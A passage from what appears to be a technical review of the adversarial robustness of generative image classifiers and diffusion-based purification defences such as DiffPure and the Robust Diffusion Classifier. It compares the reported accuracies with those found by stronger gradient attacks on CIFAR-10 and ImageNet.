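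Tiny perturbations can also greatly change the likelihood. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, used PGD to lower the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images under Glow. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 raised the average negative log-likelihood from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension. That is about 8,900 bits per image, over 400 times the log-likelihood lead one class needs over the others to make a classifier 99.999% certain. To change the label, an attacker needs only a small part of such a change to affect one class's likelihood more than another's.

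Pope and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a linear flow, which amounts to fitting one Gaussian to the data. A step away from the mean lowers the likelihood fastest along the direction where the data vary least. A step of length ε in a direction with variance v lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2v), so the drop is very large when v is very small. They also ran the attack in reverse on Glow, perturbing random-noise images until their likelihoods were close to those of real photographs.

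### The counter-example with spheres and shells

Better models might not have these faults, so Fetaya and colleagues asked whether a nearly perfect generative classifier could at least detect adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues' work on concentric spheres had not settled this. Their network misclassified points that were typical of the data, but a generative classifier might give such points a low likelihood under every class, and a detector could then reject them.

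The counter-example has two equally common classes in d dimensions:

- Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ. A small share λ₁ of it fills the ball inside the shell.
- Class 1 lies almost entirely in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3. A much smaller share λ₂ fills the same inner ball.

A point in the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model describes class 1 perfectly but simplifies class 0 by spreading it evenly over the ball and the thin shell. The ball contains very little of the data and, in high dimensions, almost none of the volume. The even spread therefore gives it a share of only 1/(1 + Δ)^d, which can be far smaller than λ₂. The model then assigns points in the ball to class 1.

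For example, let d = 300, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶. The true odds in the ball are 100 to 1 in favour of class 0, but the model's odds are 2.6 million to 1 in favour of class 1. The model still fits the true distribution very closely overall, with a KL divergence of less than 0.003 in either direction.

Nearly half of all data points lie in the thin shell, where the model classifies them correctly. An attacker can move any of them into the ball with a perturbation of about 0.1 or less. The true class is still 0, but the model now predicts class 1 with near certainty. The model also assigns the new point a density 2.6 million times higher than the original point's, so a detector that rejects low-density inputs would accept it.

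Fetaya and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the same construction works however close the model has to be to the true data distribution and however small the perturbation. They chose the model's mistake by hand, and a trained flow may never make it. Their proof still rules out a general guarantee that a generative classifier is robust because it fits the data well on average.

### Attacks on the classifier and the detector together

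For their trained flows, Fetaya and colleagues used a detector that rejects images whose likelihood is too low. The MNIST threshold let every test image through. The CIFAR-10 threshold rejected 21.4% of the real test images, so that detector is harder to fool than a practical one would be.

They adapted two attacks to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The first was the Carlini–Wagner attack, to which they added the penalty

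max( 0, −log p(x′) − T )

where x′ is the altered image and T is the detector's threshold. The penalty is zero while the detector accepts the image and grows as the image becomes less likely.

The second attack was the Boundary Attack. Fetaya and colleagues treated rejection by the detector as an eleventh class, "non-image", and aimed for a particular wrong digit or object. The attack normally starts from random noise, but the detector rejects noise, so they started from a real image of the target class, which both the classifier and the detector accept, and moved it towards the original image.

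The table shows how often each attack fooled both the classifier and the detector. The figures in brackets show how often it fooled the classifier, whether or not the detector caught it. Where there are two figures, the first is for the flow with the extra loss, and the second is for the flow that also confines class information to part of the code.

| Dataset and L2 budget | Attack | Aimed at the classifier only | Aimed at both |
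|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | Carlini–Wagner | 0%, 1% (100%, 100%) | 17%, 14% (100%, 100%) |
| MNIST, 1.5 | Boundary Attack | 43%, 36% (82%, 80%) | 0%, 0% (0%, 0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 33/255 | Carlini–Wagner | 0%, 0% (97%, 0%) | 6%, 3% (99%, 100%) |
| CIFAR-10, 33/255 | Boundary Attack | 67%, 72% (100%, 100%) | 100%, 100% (100%, 100%) |

On CIFAR-10, the modified Boundary Attack succeeded every time with a budget of 33/255 (about 0.13), roughly a quarter of the L2 limit of 0.5 common for this dataset. An evaluator with only the Carlini–Wagner results would have concluded that the detector stopped at least 94% of attacks. An attack that uses gradients should not do so much worse than one that uses only labels, so the penalty probably made the optimisation difficult. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack's 0% success rate against the second CIFAR-10 flow also looks wrong, because the harder, modified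 version always succeeded.

The 0% for the modified Boundary Attack on MNIST is also misleading. The ordinary version isn't designed to evade the detector, but it did so in 43% and 36% of cases at the same budget, so undetected adversarial examples existed for at least that many images. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that the modified attack got stuck because it has to move from one digit to another through images that the detector rejects. The ordinary attack can pass through those images.

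They describe their MNIST models as robust, but this can only refer to the detector. Without the detector, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled both classifiers on every image at an L2 budget of 1.5, while ABS kept 80% accuracy at the same budget.

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied conditional flows to ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With most of the training weight on classification, their flow reached 76.3% accuracy, close to the 77.4% of a comparable discriminative network. They found that the immunity to attack reported for simpler datasets did not carry over to ImageNet. The flow could still help detect attacks, but the CIFAR-10 results show that detection may be of little use once an attacker also targets the detector.

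### A likelihood from a differential equation

Score-based models are diffusion models that work in continuous time. They are named after the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image, which points in the direction that makes a noisy image more likely. A network s learns the score at every noise level, and a generator can follow it from pure noise to a realistic image.

The usual process adds random noise, but *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) describes a deterministic equation that gives the same distribution of images at every moment, provided that the score is exact. Each image x moves with velocity

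v(x, t, y) = h(x, t) − ½ g(t)² · s(x, t, y)

where t is time, y is the class, and h and g are fixed functions that set how fast the image fades and how much noise replaces it. By the final time T, the image has become a code x_T that should look like Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is

log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ div v dt

with the integral running from 0 to T. The divergence, div v, measures how fast the motion expands volume around the moving image. Its integral does the same job as the log-determinant in a flow, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) points out that the equation is in fact a continuous normalising flow. In the one-pixel example, a velocity of −0.693x halves the pixel in one unit of time. The divergence is −0.693 throughout, and its integral is the logarithm of one half, as before.

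In practice, the likelihood is an estimate. A numerical solver follows the path in small steps. The divergence is a sum of 3,072 derivatives, so the method estimates it by drawing a random vector u and computing uᵀ(∂v/∂x)u, which equals the divergence on average. Averaging enough draws makes this estimate as accurate as desired.

Even an accurate likelihood estimate may not describe the data well. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), the usual training objective does not guarantee that the diffusion ODE's distribution is close to the true one when the learned score is imperfect.

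Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, turned this model into a classifier. Separate models for each class overfitted, so they trained one network that receives the label as an extra input. To classify an image, they solve the equation once for each of the ten labels and choose the one with the highest likelihood. The whole path depends on the label, so the volume terms do not cancel as they do in the conditional flows.

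### The adjoint gradient

A PGD attack on this classifier requires the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the original image. Ordinary backpropagation must store the network's internal values at every step of the solver to compute it. The adjoint method avoids this by solving a second equation backwards in time.

Let a(t) be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the moving image at time t. At the end of the path, a(T) is the gradient of the Gaussian log-density at x_T, which is easy to compute. The attacker then solves

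da/dt = −aᵀ · ∂v/∂x − ∂(div v)/∂x

from T back to 0, and a(0) is the gradient for the original image. In the one-pixel example, an image with value 1 ends at 0.5, where the Gaussian log-density has a slope of −0.5. The divergence is constant, so the last term is zero, and solving backwards halves the slope to −0.25. The log-density of a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 has exactly this slope at 1.

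For a real model, the last term takes the most computation. The divergence already contains derivatives of the network, so its gradient needs second derivatives. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided building the full matrices by computing products of these derivatives with vectors, and they checked the result against numerical estimates.

A single forward and backward pass still took about 90 minutes on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. At that rate, 40 steps of PGD would take 60 hours. This is much slower than attacking an ordinary network, but the adjoint method gives the true gradient, apart from numerical error and the random estimate of the divergence. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess how a search would respond to a change in the image.

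### From 95% to zero

The classifier labelled 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the 95.42% of a discriminative network. It also achieved 3.11 bits per dimension, a better likelihood than that of the flows of Fetaya and colleagues. Earlier generative classifiers had generally reached high accuracy only with worse likelihoods.

Because the attack requires so much computation, Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 216 images. PGD fooled the classifier on every one, both at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and at an L2 limit of 0.5. If those images are typical, the true robust accuracy at either limit is very unlikely to exceed 1.4%.

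For comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues list an adversarially trained network's accuracy as 82.32% under the L∞ attack and 66.56% under the L2 attack, but these figures appear to be swapped. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, who trained the network, report 66.56% for the L∞ limit of 8/255 in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Another table by Zimmermann and colleagues lists 67.3% accuracy for the flow of Mackowiak and colleagues as a CIFAR-10 result, but that figure comes from ImageNet. Neither discrepancy affects the result for the score-based classifier.

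The classifier's training as a denoiser helped a little with random noise. On CIFAR-10 images with common faults such as blur, fog and noise, it scored 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. With the noisy images excluded from the test, it scored 75.7% and the discriminative network 80.2%.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) presented JEM, a related approach that trains one network to model images and labels together, and listed robustness to adversarial examples among its benefits. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), Chen, Dong and colleagues measured JEM's accuracy at 8.2% against adversarial perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 26.4% against those with an L2 limit of 0.5.

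Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) also reported strong robustness in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. Zimmermann and colleagues describe their own finding as contrary to this, but both results could be true because Yoon and colleagues used a score-based model only for purification. Their original figure was too high, however. Croce and colleagues reduced it from 69.7% to 33.7% at 8/255 by averaging gradients over the defence's random choices. Purification did provide some protection, since the network scored 0% without it.

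### Blends of two images

Fetaya and colleagues looked for the cause of the CIFAR-10 failures by blending pairs of real images from different classes, pixel by pixel. A good model should give a low likelihood to an equal blend of a cat and a lorry. They checked 100 blends for each pair, ranging from entirely one image to entirely the other.

On MNIST, the flow's likelihood fell between the two digits, as hoped, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real images they were made from, and the detector accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs. This explains why the modified Boundary Attack could move so easily from one photograph to another.

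Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on their score-based classifier with 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. The likelihood was generally lower for blends of two images than for the images themselves, as it should be. PGD still fooled the classifier every time, so high likelihoods for blends cannot be the general reason generative classifiers fail on natural images.

This should not be surprising, because adversarial perturbations are much shorter than the distance between two photographs. Images that differ by 0.2 at every pixel value are 11 apart in the L2 norm, so a perturbation of 0.5 covers less than 5% of that distance. The likelihood halfway between two images has little to do with whether an adversarial example exists close to the original, although it matters to an attack that has to change one image into the other.

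The result also doesn't undermine Fetaya and colleagues' explanation of why their detector failed, because Zimmermann and colleagues attacked only the classifier. A detector based on the score-based model might be harder to fool, but it would have its own weaknesses, since the model gave blurred images higher likelihoods even though it classified them less accurately.

### Why results on MNIST do not carry over

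Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to "class-unrelated entropy". If you know that an image shows a 7, you can predict most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat tells you little about the cat's position or the background. Most of what a generative model has to learn about photographs therefore doesn't affect the label.

They tested this by putting MNIST digits on grey backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The flow still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it needed 4.58 bits per dimension, compared with 1.10 for plain MNIST. Blends of these images also became as likely as real ones. The digits were the same, so the backgrounds must have caused the change. This is good evidence about why likelihood fails as a detector, but blends are weaker evidence about small perturbations, for the reason above.

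Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that ABS may have done so well because its scores rely on Euclidean distance. Pixel distance is a useful guide to whether two digits look alike, but a poor one for photographs, where a small camera shift can change nearly every pixel.

The MNIST flows fit this explanation. They classified the same digits as ABS but did not score them by pixel distance, and the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled them every time at a budget where ABS usually remained correct. Simple images are therefore not enough to make a generative classifier robust. The advantage of ABS may still be exaggerated, because its latent search forced attackers to estimate gradients. This is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since the estimated lower bound on the robustness of ABS does not depend on any attack.

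The other explanation Zimmermann and colleagues consider is the size of the latent code. They credit Chen and colleagues, who designed the inversion attack, with the hypothesis that a robust generative classifier needs a code with few dimensions. This fits their results for ABS, which became easier to fool when the code was longer. Flows and score-based models have codes as large as the image, so they can represent any perturbation exactly.

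A small code may well help, but robust accuracy can stay above zero even with a large one. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested a plain diffusion classifier, which also works with the full image. It kept 35.9% accuracy at the L∞ limit of 8/255 and 77.0% at the L2 limit of 0.5, where the score-based classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The two classifiers use different networks, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap. One possible reason for the gap is that the diffusion classifier computes its class score by averaging denoising errors over many noise levels, whereas the score-based classifier follows a single path from the exact pixels of the input.

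## DiffPure and attacks through the denoising process

DiffPure cleans an image with a diffusion model, where Defense-GAN used a latent search, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. In 2022 its designers reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, ahead of the adversarially trained networks they compared it with. Within about two years, three groups had reduced that accuracy to around 45%, mainly by computing better gradients.

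### How DiffPure cleans an image

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which first mixes the image with random noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise as it goes. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs retraining.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily more alike. But too much noise erases the object in the picture, so the defence has to stop adding it early. For CIFAR-10, they stopped a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, the standard deviation of the noise at that point is about five times the largest pixel change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

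They tested the defence on 512 images with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Later papers use the figure for the classifier they attack as their baseline.

When they made the denoising steps deterministic, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. They suggested that the randomness was protecting the classifier, but it could also have been making the strongest attacks harder to find.

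### Three obstacles and the adjoint method

An attacker has to trace the gradient back through the classifier and then through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation needs so much memory that Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 GB, while DiffPure typically takes about 100. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, add that gradients can vanish or explode across the thousands of layers in the full chain, and that the random noise changes the gradient on every run.

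Nie and colleagues dealt with the memory problem using the adjoint method, which Zimmermann and colleagues had also used on their score-based classifier. The method reconstructs the intermediate images by working backwards from the purified one. But the solver takes finite steps, so the reconstructed images differ slightly from the ones computed during purification.

For example, suppose a solver step changes one pixel from x to x − x²/4. A pixel of value 1 becomes 0.75, and the true derivative of the step is 1 − x/2 = 0.5. A simple adjoint solver has only the end value, 0.75, so it computes the derivative there and gets 0.625. It also reconstructs the starting value as 0.89 instead of 1. Smaller steps would reduce both errors, but the errors can add up over a hundred steps through a deep network.

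Lee and Kim measured how much this mattered. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients, and 46.84% when it used gradients from ordinary backpropagation through a shortened denoising process. They found the same fault in SODEF, a defence that adds a differential equation to a classifier. The classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with exact gradients the accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

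### Checkpointing, surrogates and larger steps

Gradient checkpointing computes exact gradients with much less memory. The attacker runs the purification once and saves only the image after each step. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning each step from its saved image with the same noise, computing the gradient through it, and freeing the memory before moving to the next. CIFAR-10 images are small, so saving a hundred of them takes little memory. Kang and colleagues used this method on chains of 1,000 steps with almost constant memory. The method needs extra computation because every step has to run again.

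Lee and Kim's alternative, the surrogate process, removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, such as five. The attacker differentiates through this shorter process, then tests the adversarial image on the full defence. Unlike BPDA, the attack uses its substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. It probably works because the surrogate is a real denoiser that behaves much like the original. BPDA with the identity function was a far weaker attack and left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy.

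The choice of attack mattered too. Even with surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, while PGD with EOT lowered it to 46.84%. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as the defence mislabels it, and when the defence is random, that error may be luck. Kang and colleagues keep optimising such images to make them fool the defence more reliably.

Chen, Dong and colleagues, whose Robust Diffusion Classifier is a later alternative to DiffPure, combined checkpointing with 200 PGD steps. Their measurements suggested averaging over 640 purifications at each step, but they used ten to save time and took large steps of 1/255, which can make up for noisy gradients. If the gradient's sign at some pixel is right 55% of the time, the pixel moves in the right direction by an average of a tenth of a step per iteration, or 20 steps over the whole attack. With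 steps of 1/255, that is more than enough to reach the budget of 8/255, whereas steps of 0.2/255 would use only half of it.

### DiffAttack's loss on intermediate images

Kang and colleagues also tried to shorten the path that the gradient has to travel. A loss on the classifier's output must pass back through the whole chain, so they added a second loss on the images inside it:

L = L_class + λ · E( w(t) · d(x_t, x′_t) )

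Here x_t is the image at noise level t while DiffPure is adding noise, x′_t is the image at the same level while it is removing noise, d is the distance between them, and w(t) is a weight. The attacker maximises L, so the second term pushes the denoising path away from the noising path. The purified image is then a poor reconstruction, which the classifier is more likely to mislabel. The weight λ has to be moderate, because a large one favours the second term over changing the label. The extra loss worked best when applied to the whole process rather than only the first or last third.

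The table compares the results at 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| PGD, surrogate gradients (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack (Kang and colleagues) | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| PGD, checkpointed gradients (Chen and colleagues) | not reported | 44.53% |

DiffAttack did no better than plain PGD with good gradients, so its extra loss may have contributed little. On the larger classifier, both attacks with checkpointing beat the surrogate by about six points, which suggests that the shortcut sometimes weakens the attack. Smaller differences mean little, because a test on 512 images has a standard error of about two points. *ADBM* (2024), which introduced another purifier, also re-tested DiffPure. Liu and Wei (2025) quote the result as 45.83% in *Demystifying Adversarial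 Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

Gradient-free attacks, a common check for gradient masking, would not have revealed the faulty adjoint gradients. Kang and colleagues found that SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left accuracy at 83.37%, which made attacks using the adjoint gradients look effective by comparison.

Lee and Kim's results reversed DiffPure's reported advantage over adversarial training. Under PGD, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 66.01%, 19 points above DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had reported that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved it, but Lee and Kim found that this lowered one such network's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

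Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as a defense against types of attack it had not been prepared for. They reported 55.0% accuracy under StAdv, which bends an image slightly instead of changing its brightness. Chen and colleagues measured 12.89% when they tested DiffPure with a different classifier.

### When the attacker knows the noise

All these attackers knew how DiffPure draws its noise but not the values it would draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker those values too. The paper's purifier had 47.27% robust accuracy at 8/255 in the ordinary white-box setting, 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise added at the start, 35.25% when it knew the noise added during denoising, and 16.80% when it knew both.

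Liu and colleagues measured the 16.8% on their own version of DiffPure, which has a smaller denoising network, so the right comparison is with 47.27%. Liu and Wei list the 16.8% after Lee and Kim's 46.84%, which makes it look like a further drop from that figure.

The 16.80% figure also assumes that the attacker knows the random noise. Suppose a defence picks one of ten networks at random for each image, and each network has a different weakness. An attacker who knows which network was picked always succeeds, while one who doesn't succeeds one time in ten. The defence therefore has 0% robust accuracy against the first attacker and 90% against the second. The first case is realistic if the attacker can learn or predict the seed of the random number generator. If the noise is fresh and secret, the 16.80% measures how well each individual purification resists attack, not how often a real attacker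 would succeed.

The remaining 30 points are real protection only if no single perturbation can defeat most noise draws. If one can, the randomness only makes it hard to find, which is gradient masking. Liu and colleagues doubt that such a perturbation exists. When they attacked 128 known noise draws at once, the loss rose much less than when they attacked a single draw. However, they took only one step along the average gradient, and a better search might have found such a perturbation.

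Liu and Wei call the effect gradient masking and argue that EOT can't remove it. When they fixed the noise in a similar purifier, its accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. With random noise and EOT, it was 59.3%. The directions of perturbations made for two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to just 0.17. They consider EOT a transfer attack because it optimises against an average of many purifications and is then tested on a single new one. This explains why the attack is weak against any one draw, but it doesn't prove that a better attack on all of them exists.

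They also tested whether DiffPure moves an adversarial image back towards the original, and found that it moves the image further away. The average L2 distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 to 3.64. When the noise is fixed, however, purification brings different perturbed versions of an image closer together, shrinking the radius of the group from 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that shrank the group more were also more robust with fixed noise, and an undefended classifier scores zero at this perturbation budget, so some of the protection is real.

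### Selective attacks and repeated submissions

EOT gives every sampled purification an equal say, even those that no shared perturbation can fool. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that their gradients can cancel out the useful ones. Their attack therefore concentrates on purifications that appear to share a weakness:

1. Purify the current image several times with different noise.
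2. Use the loss and gradient for each result to estimate how likely it is that one perturbation could fool it along with many of the others.
3. Average the gradients at the purified images, giving more weight to the likely ones.
4. Send this average back through a single representative purification, and update the image.

The last step, which they call gradient grafting, saves most of the computation because the attacker backpropagates through the denoising chain once instead of once per sample. It assumes that different purifications respond similarly to a change in the image, but the low correlations that Liu and Wei found give some reason to doubt this.

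Wang and colleagues also measure the share of images that DiffPure labels correctly every time over repeated submissions, because someone trying to fool a login system needs only one success. At a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's average accuracy was 69.80% under PGD and 66.62% under DiffHammer, but the share labelled correctly every time was 41.02% and 35.16%, respectively. Most of the drop comes from the stricter standard, not the new attack. Even without an attack, DiffPure labelled only 76.56% of images correctly every time. DiffHammer's clearest advantage is speed, since it came close to its best result in 26 iterations, while PGD needed over 110.

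*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes DiffPure's reputation to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once. A defender could instead purify an image many times and take a majority vote, but *DiffBreak* adapts a method for removing deepfake watermarks to produce perturbations that defeat purification even under such a vote.

Kassis and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues about which part of the defense fails. Chen and colleagues observed that the purified image still shows the original object with traces of the perturbation, and blamed the classifier. Kassis and colleagues argue that gradient attacks in effect target the diffusion model and change what it produces. If they are right, a better classifier will not be enough, and Lee and Kim's result with the adversarially trained network also suggests this.

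### Newer purifiers

Some purifiers appeared robust largely because they blocked gradients. GDMP steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input. Its accuracy under BPDA was 75.59%, which Lee and Kim reduced to 24.06% with surrogate gradients. Without the steering, its accuracy would have been 38.44%, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the perturbation. The accuracy of DISCO, which cleans images without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

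Lee and Kim's own purifier may have a milder form of the problem. It runs eight rounds of adding and removing noise, starting with small amounts, and it reached 55.82% with WideResNet-28-10. But in their earlier tests, an attack on a five-round defence worked better when it simulated only three rounds. Simulating more of the defence should not weaken an attack, so gradients through many rounds were probably becoming less useful.

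Liu and colleagues tried to improve purification by training the diffusion model on perturbations designed to fool a classifier. Under their strongest attack, with 200 steps and 20 purifications per step, this raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. The training also helped a smaller purifier when the attacker knew all the noise, so the gain doesn't come only from randomness. They also proposed adding more randomness to make the attacker's gradients noisier. This raised robust accuracy in preliminary tests, but a better attack may remove this kind of gain.

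*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) combines smoothing with a diffusion model that sharpens the image. It reports 68.13% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier under PGD with EOT at 4/255, less than seven points below its clean accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 38.71% for DiffPure at the same limit. Such a small drop in accuracy under attack is a reason to check the gradients with a surrogate or checkpointing before attributing the robustness to the purifier.

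By 2026, the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* had become a test for new purifiers. It changes broad patterns in the image and uses a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a fixed pixel limit. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while its own purifier remained substantially more robust. This result isn't comparable with the 45% at 8/255, because the attacker may make different and possibly larger changes. The test also used only 64 images, because 100 attack steps with 20 purifications each were too slow for more.

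## Diffusion classifiers that optimise the input first

Chen and colleagues blamed DiffPure's weakness on the ordinary classifier it relies on, so they designed an alternative without one. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier first adjusts the image to make it more likely under a diffusion model, then uses the same model to choose the label.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images attacked at an L∞ limit of 8/255, the diffusion classifier alone kept 35.94% accuracy. Optimising the input first raised this to 75.67%, compared with 70.90% for the best adversarially trained network tested. More than half of the measured robustness therefore comes from this optimisation, which is also the hardest part to differentiate.

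### From denoising error to a class score

A diffusion classifier picks the class whose label best helps the network predict the noise in noisy copies of the image. The correct label usually helps most, because it narrows down what the image under the noise could be. Written out, the score of class y is

s(x, y) = −E( w(t) · ‖ n̂(x_t, t, y) − n ‖² )

Here n is the random noise, x_t is the image mixed with that noise at level t, n̂ is the network's prediction of n, and w(t) is a weight. E is the average over noise levels and noise draws. Up to a constant, the score is an evidence lower bound (ELBO) on log p(x|y).

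If each class contains only one image, the score reduces to a distance. Suppose images have a single pixel, class A contains only the value 0, and class B only the value 1. Given label A, the best prediction treats everything in the noisy pixel as noise added to 0. The random noise cancels out, so the error depends only on how far the pixel's original value x is from 0. For x = 0.3, at the level where image and noise have equal weight, the squared error is 0.09 under A and 0.49 under B, so the classifier picks A. Real classes contain many images, and the network has to learn what they look like, so any fault in the model affects the scores.

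Chen and colleagues average over all the noise levels instead of sampling a few. Using fewer levels hardly affected accuracy on clean images but clearly lowered robust accuracy. The full calculation took almost ten seconds per image, because it is repeated at every noise level for each of the ten classes. To speed it up, they changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for every class in a single pass, a design they call multi-head diffusion.

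This network was difficult to train. With the usual denoising loss, its predictions were nearly the same for every class, and it labelled only 60% of images correctly. Switching to a classification loss raised accuracy on test images to 82.48% but left robust accuracy at 0%. Training the network to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model finally worked.

### Likelihood maximisation

When Chen and colleagues examined adversarial images, they found much larger denoising errors than an ideal model would make. They concluded that the model's density was inaccurate there, or that the ELBO was too far below the true likelihood. Lowering the error for the true class would help, but the classifier doesn't have the true label. It therefore lowers the error of the model without a label, looking for the image x̂ that minimises

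E( w(t) · ‖ n̂(x̂_t, t) − n ‖² )   subject to   ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The procedure is short:

1. Start with x̂ equal to the input x.
2. Draw one noise level and one sample of noise, and compute the gradient of the denoising error with respect to x̂.
3. Normalise the gradient and add it to a running total of the earlier ones.
4. Move x̂ in the direction that lowers the error, and clip every pixel to within 8/255 of its value in x.
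5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five moves, then compute the class scores for x̂.

If the limit is too small, x̂ can't move far enough to remove the perturbation, but if it is too large, the optimisation may turn the image into a member of another class.

The table shows each part's contribution separately. "Averaged" means each move uses all the noise levels, and "random" means it uses one.

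| Classifier | Optimisation step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Averaged | 95.04% | 2.34% |
| Ordinary network | Random | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| Diffusion classifier | None | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Diffusion classifier | Averaged | 93.16% | 73.24% |
| Diffusion classifier | Random | 88.18% | 80.07% |
| Diffusion classifier, multi-head | Random | 89.85% | 75.67% |

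Nearly all of the ordinary network's gain comes from the random draws. Chen and colleagues argue that the draws smooth out the small regions where adversarial examples lie. They say the randomness does more than hinder the attack, because they had allowed for it by averaging 100 gradients. DiffPure is a reason for caution, because its accuracy also seemed to depend heavily on randomness until attackers computed better gradients. The diffusion classifier depends much less on the random draws, which add only seven points.

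It is harder to explain why the averaged step doubles the diffusion classifier's robust accuracy but leaves an ordinary network almost defenceless. Chen and colleagues argue that the step moves images to where the diffusion model, not some other network, assigns a high likelihood. A less favourable explanation is also possible, because the step reduces nearly the same error that the class scores compare and so may partly undo a perturbation aimed at those scores. An attack not designed for this would perform worse against the diffusion classifier than against an ordinary network.

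### BPDA and exact gradients

The main attack, which produced the 75.67% figure, does not differentiate through the optimisation. Each optimisation step follows a gradient, so differentiating through it requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a great deal of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used BPDA, treating the optimisation as the identity function when computing gradients, and passed the resulting gradients to AutoAttack.

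They checked this shortcut against exact gradients, but had enough memory to do so only for a classifier that makes one move instead of five. That classifier's accuracy was 69.53% when attacked with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images. They concluded that BPDA was sufficient.

This evidence is useful because a single move provides most of the gain over the plain diffusion classifier. But the agreement may not hold for five moves. If each move removes 30% of some component of the perturbation, one move leaves 70% of it and five leave 17%, while BPDA assumes 100% remains in both cases.

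The two attacks may also have agreed because they were almost the same attack. If the optimisation pushes a pixel to its limit, the result is x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + 8/255 or x̂ᵢ = xᵢ − 8/255. Either way, the exact derivative with respect to xᵢ is 1, which is what BPDA assumes. If a small change to the image then reverses the direction of the move at that pixel, x̂ᵢ jumps by 16/255, twice the attacker's budget. Both attacks miss this jump because it does not show up in any gradient. The paper does not make this argument.

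Whether most pixels reach the limit depends on how the code normalises the gradient. The published algorithm divides it by the sum of its absolute values. With the stated step size of 0.1, five moves would then change the average pixel by at most 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level. Such changes could hardly explain the gain, or why the choice of limit mattered in the tests. The code may therefore divide by the average absolute value. The first move alone would then change the average pixel by 0.1 before clipping, three times the limit, and most pixels would reach the limit.

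AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients and could in principle exploit the jumps, but the classifier's random draws make such attacks less reliable. Computing exact gradients through all five moves would be a more direct test. Checkpointing each move separately, as attackers did with DiffPure, should need little more memory than a single move, although it would take longer.

### The Lagrange attack

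Chen and colleagues also tried to find adversarial images that the optimisation would leave alone. Their Lagrange attack minimises

log p(y|x′) + λ · E( w(t) · ‖ n̂(x′_t, t) − n ‖² )

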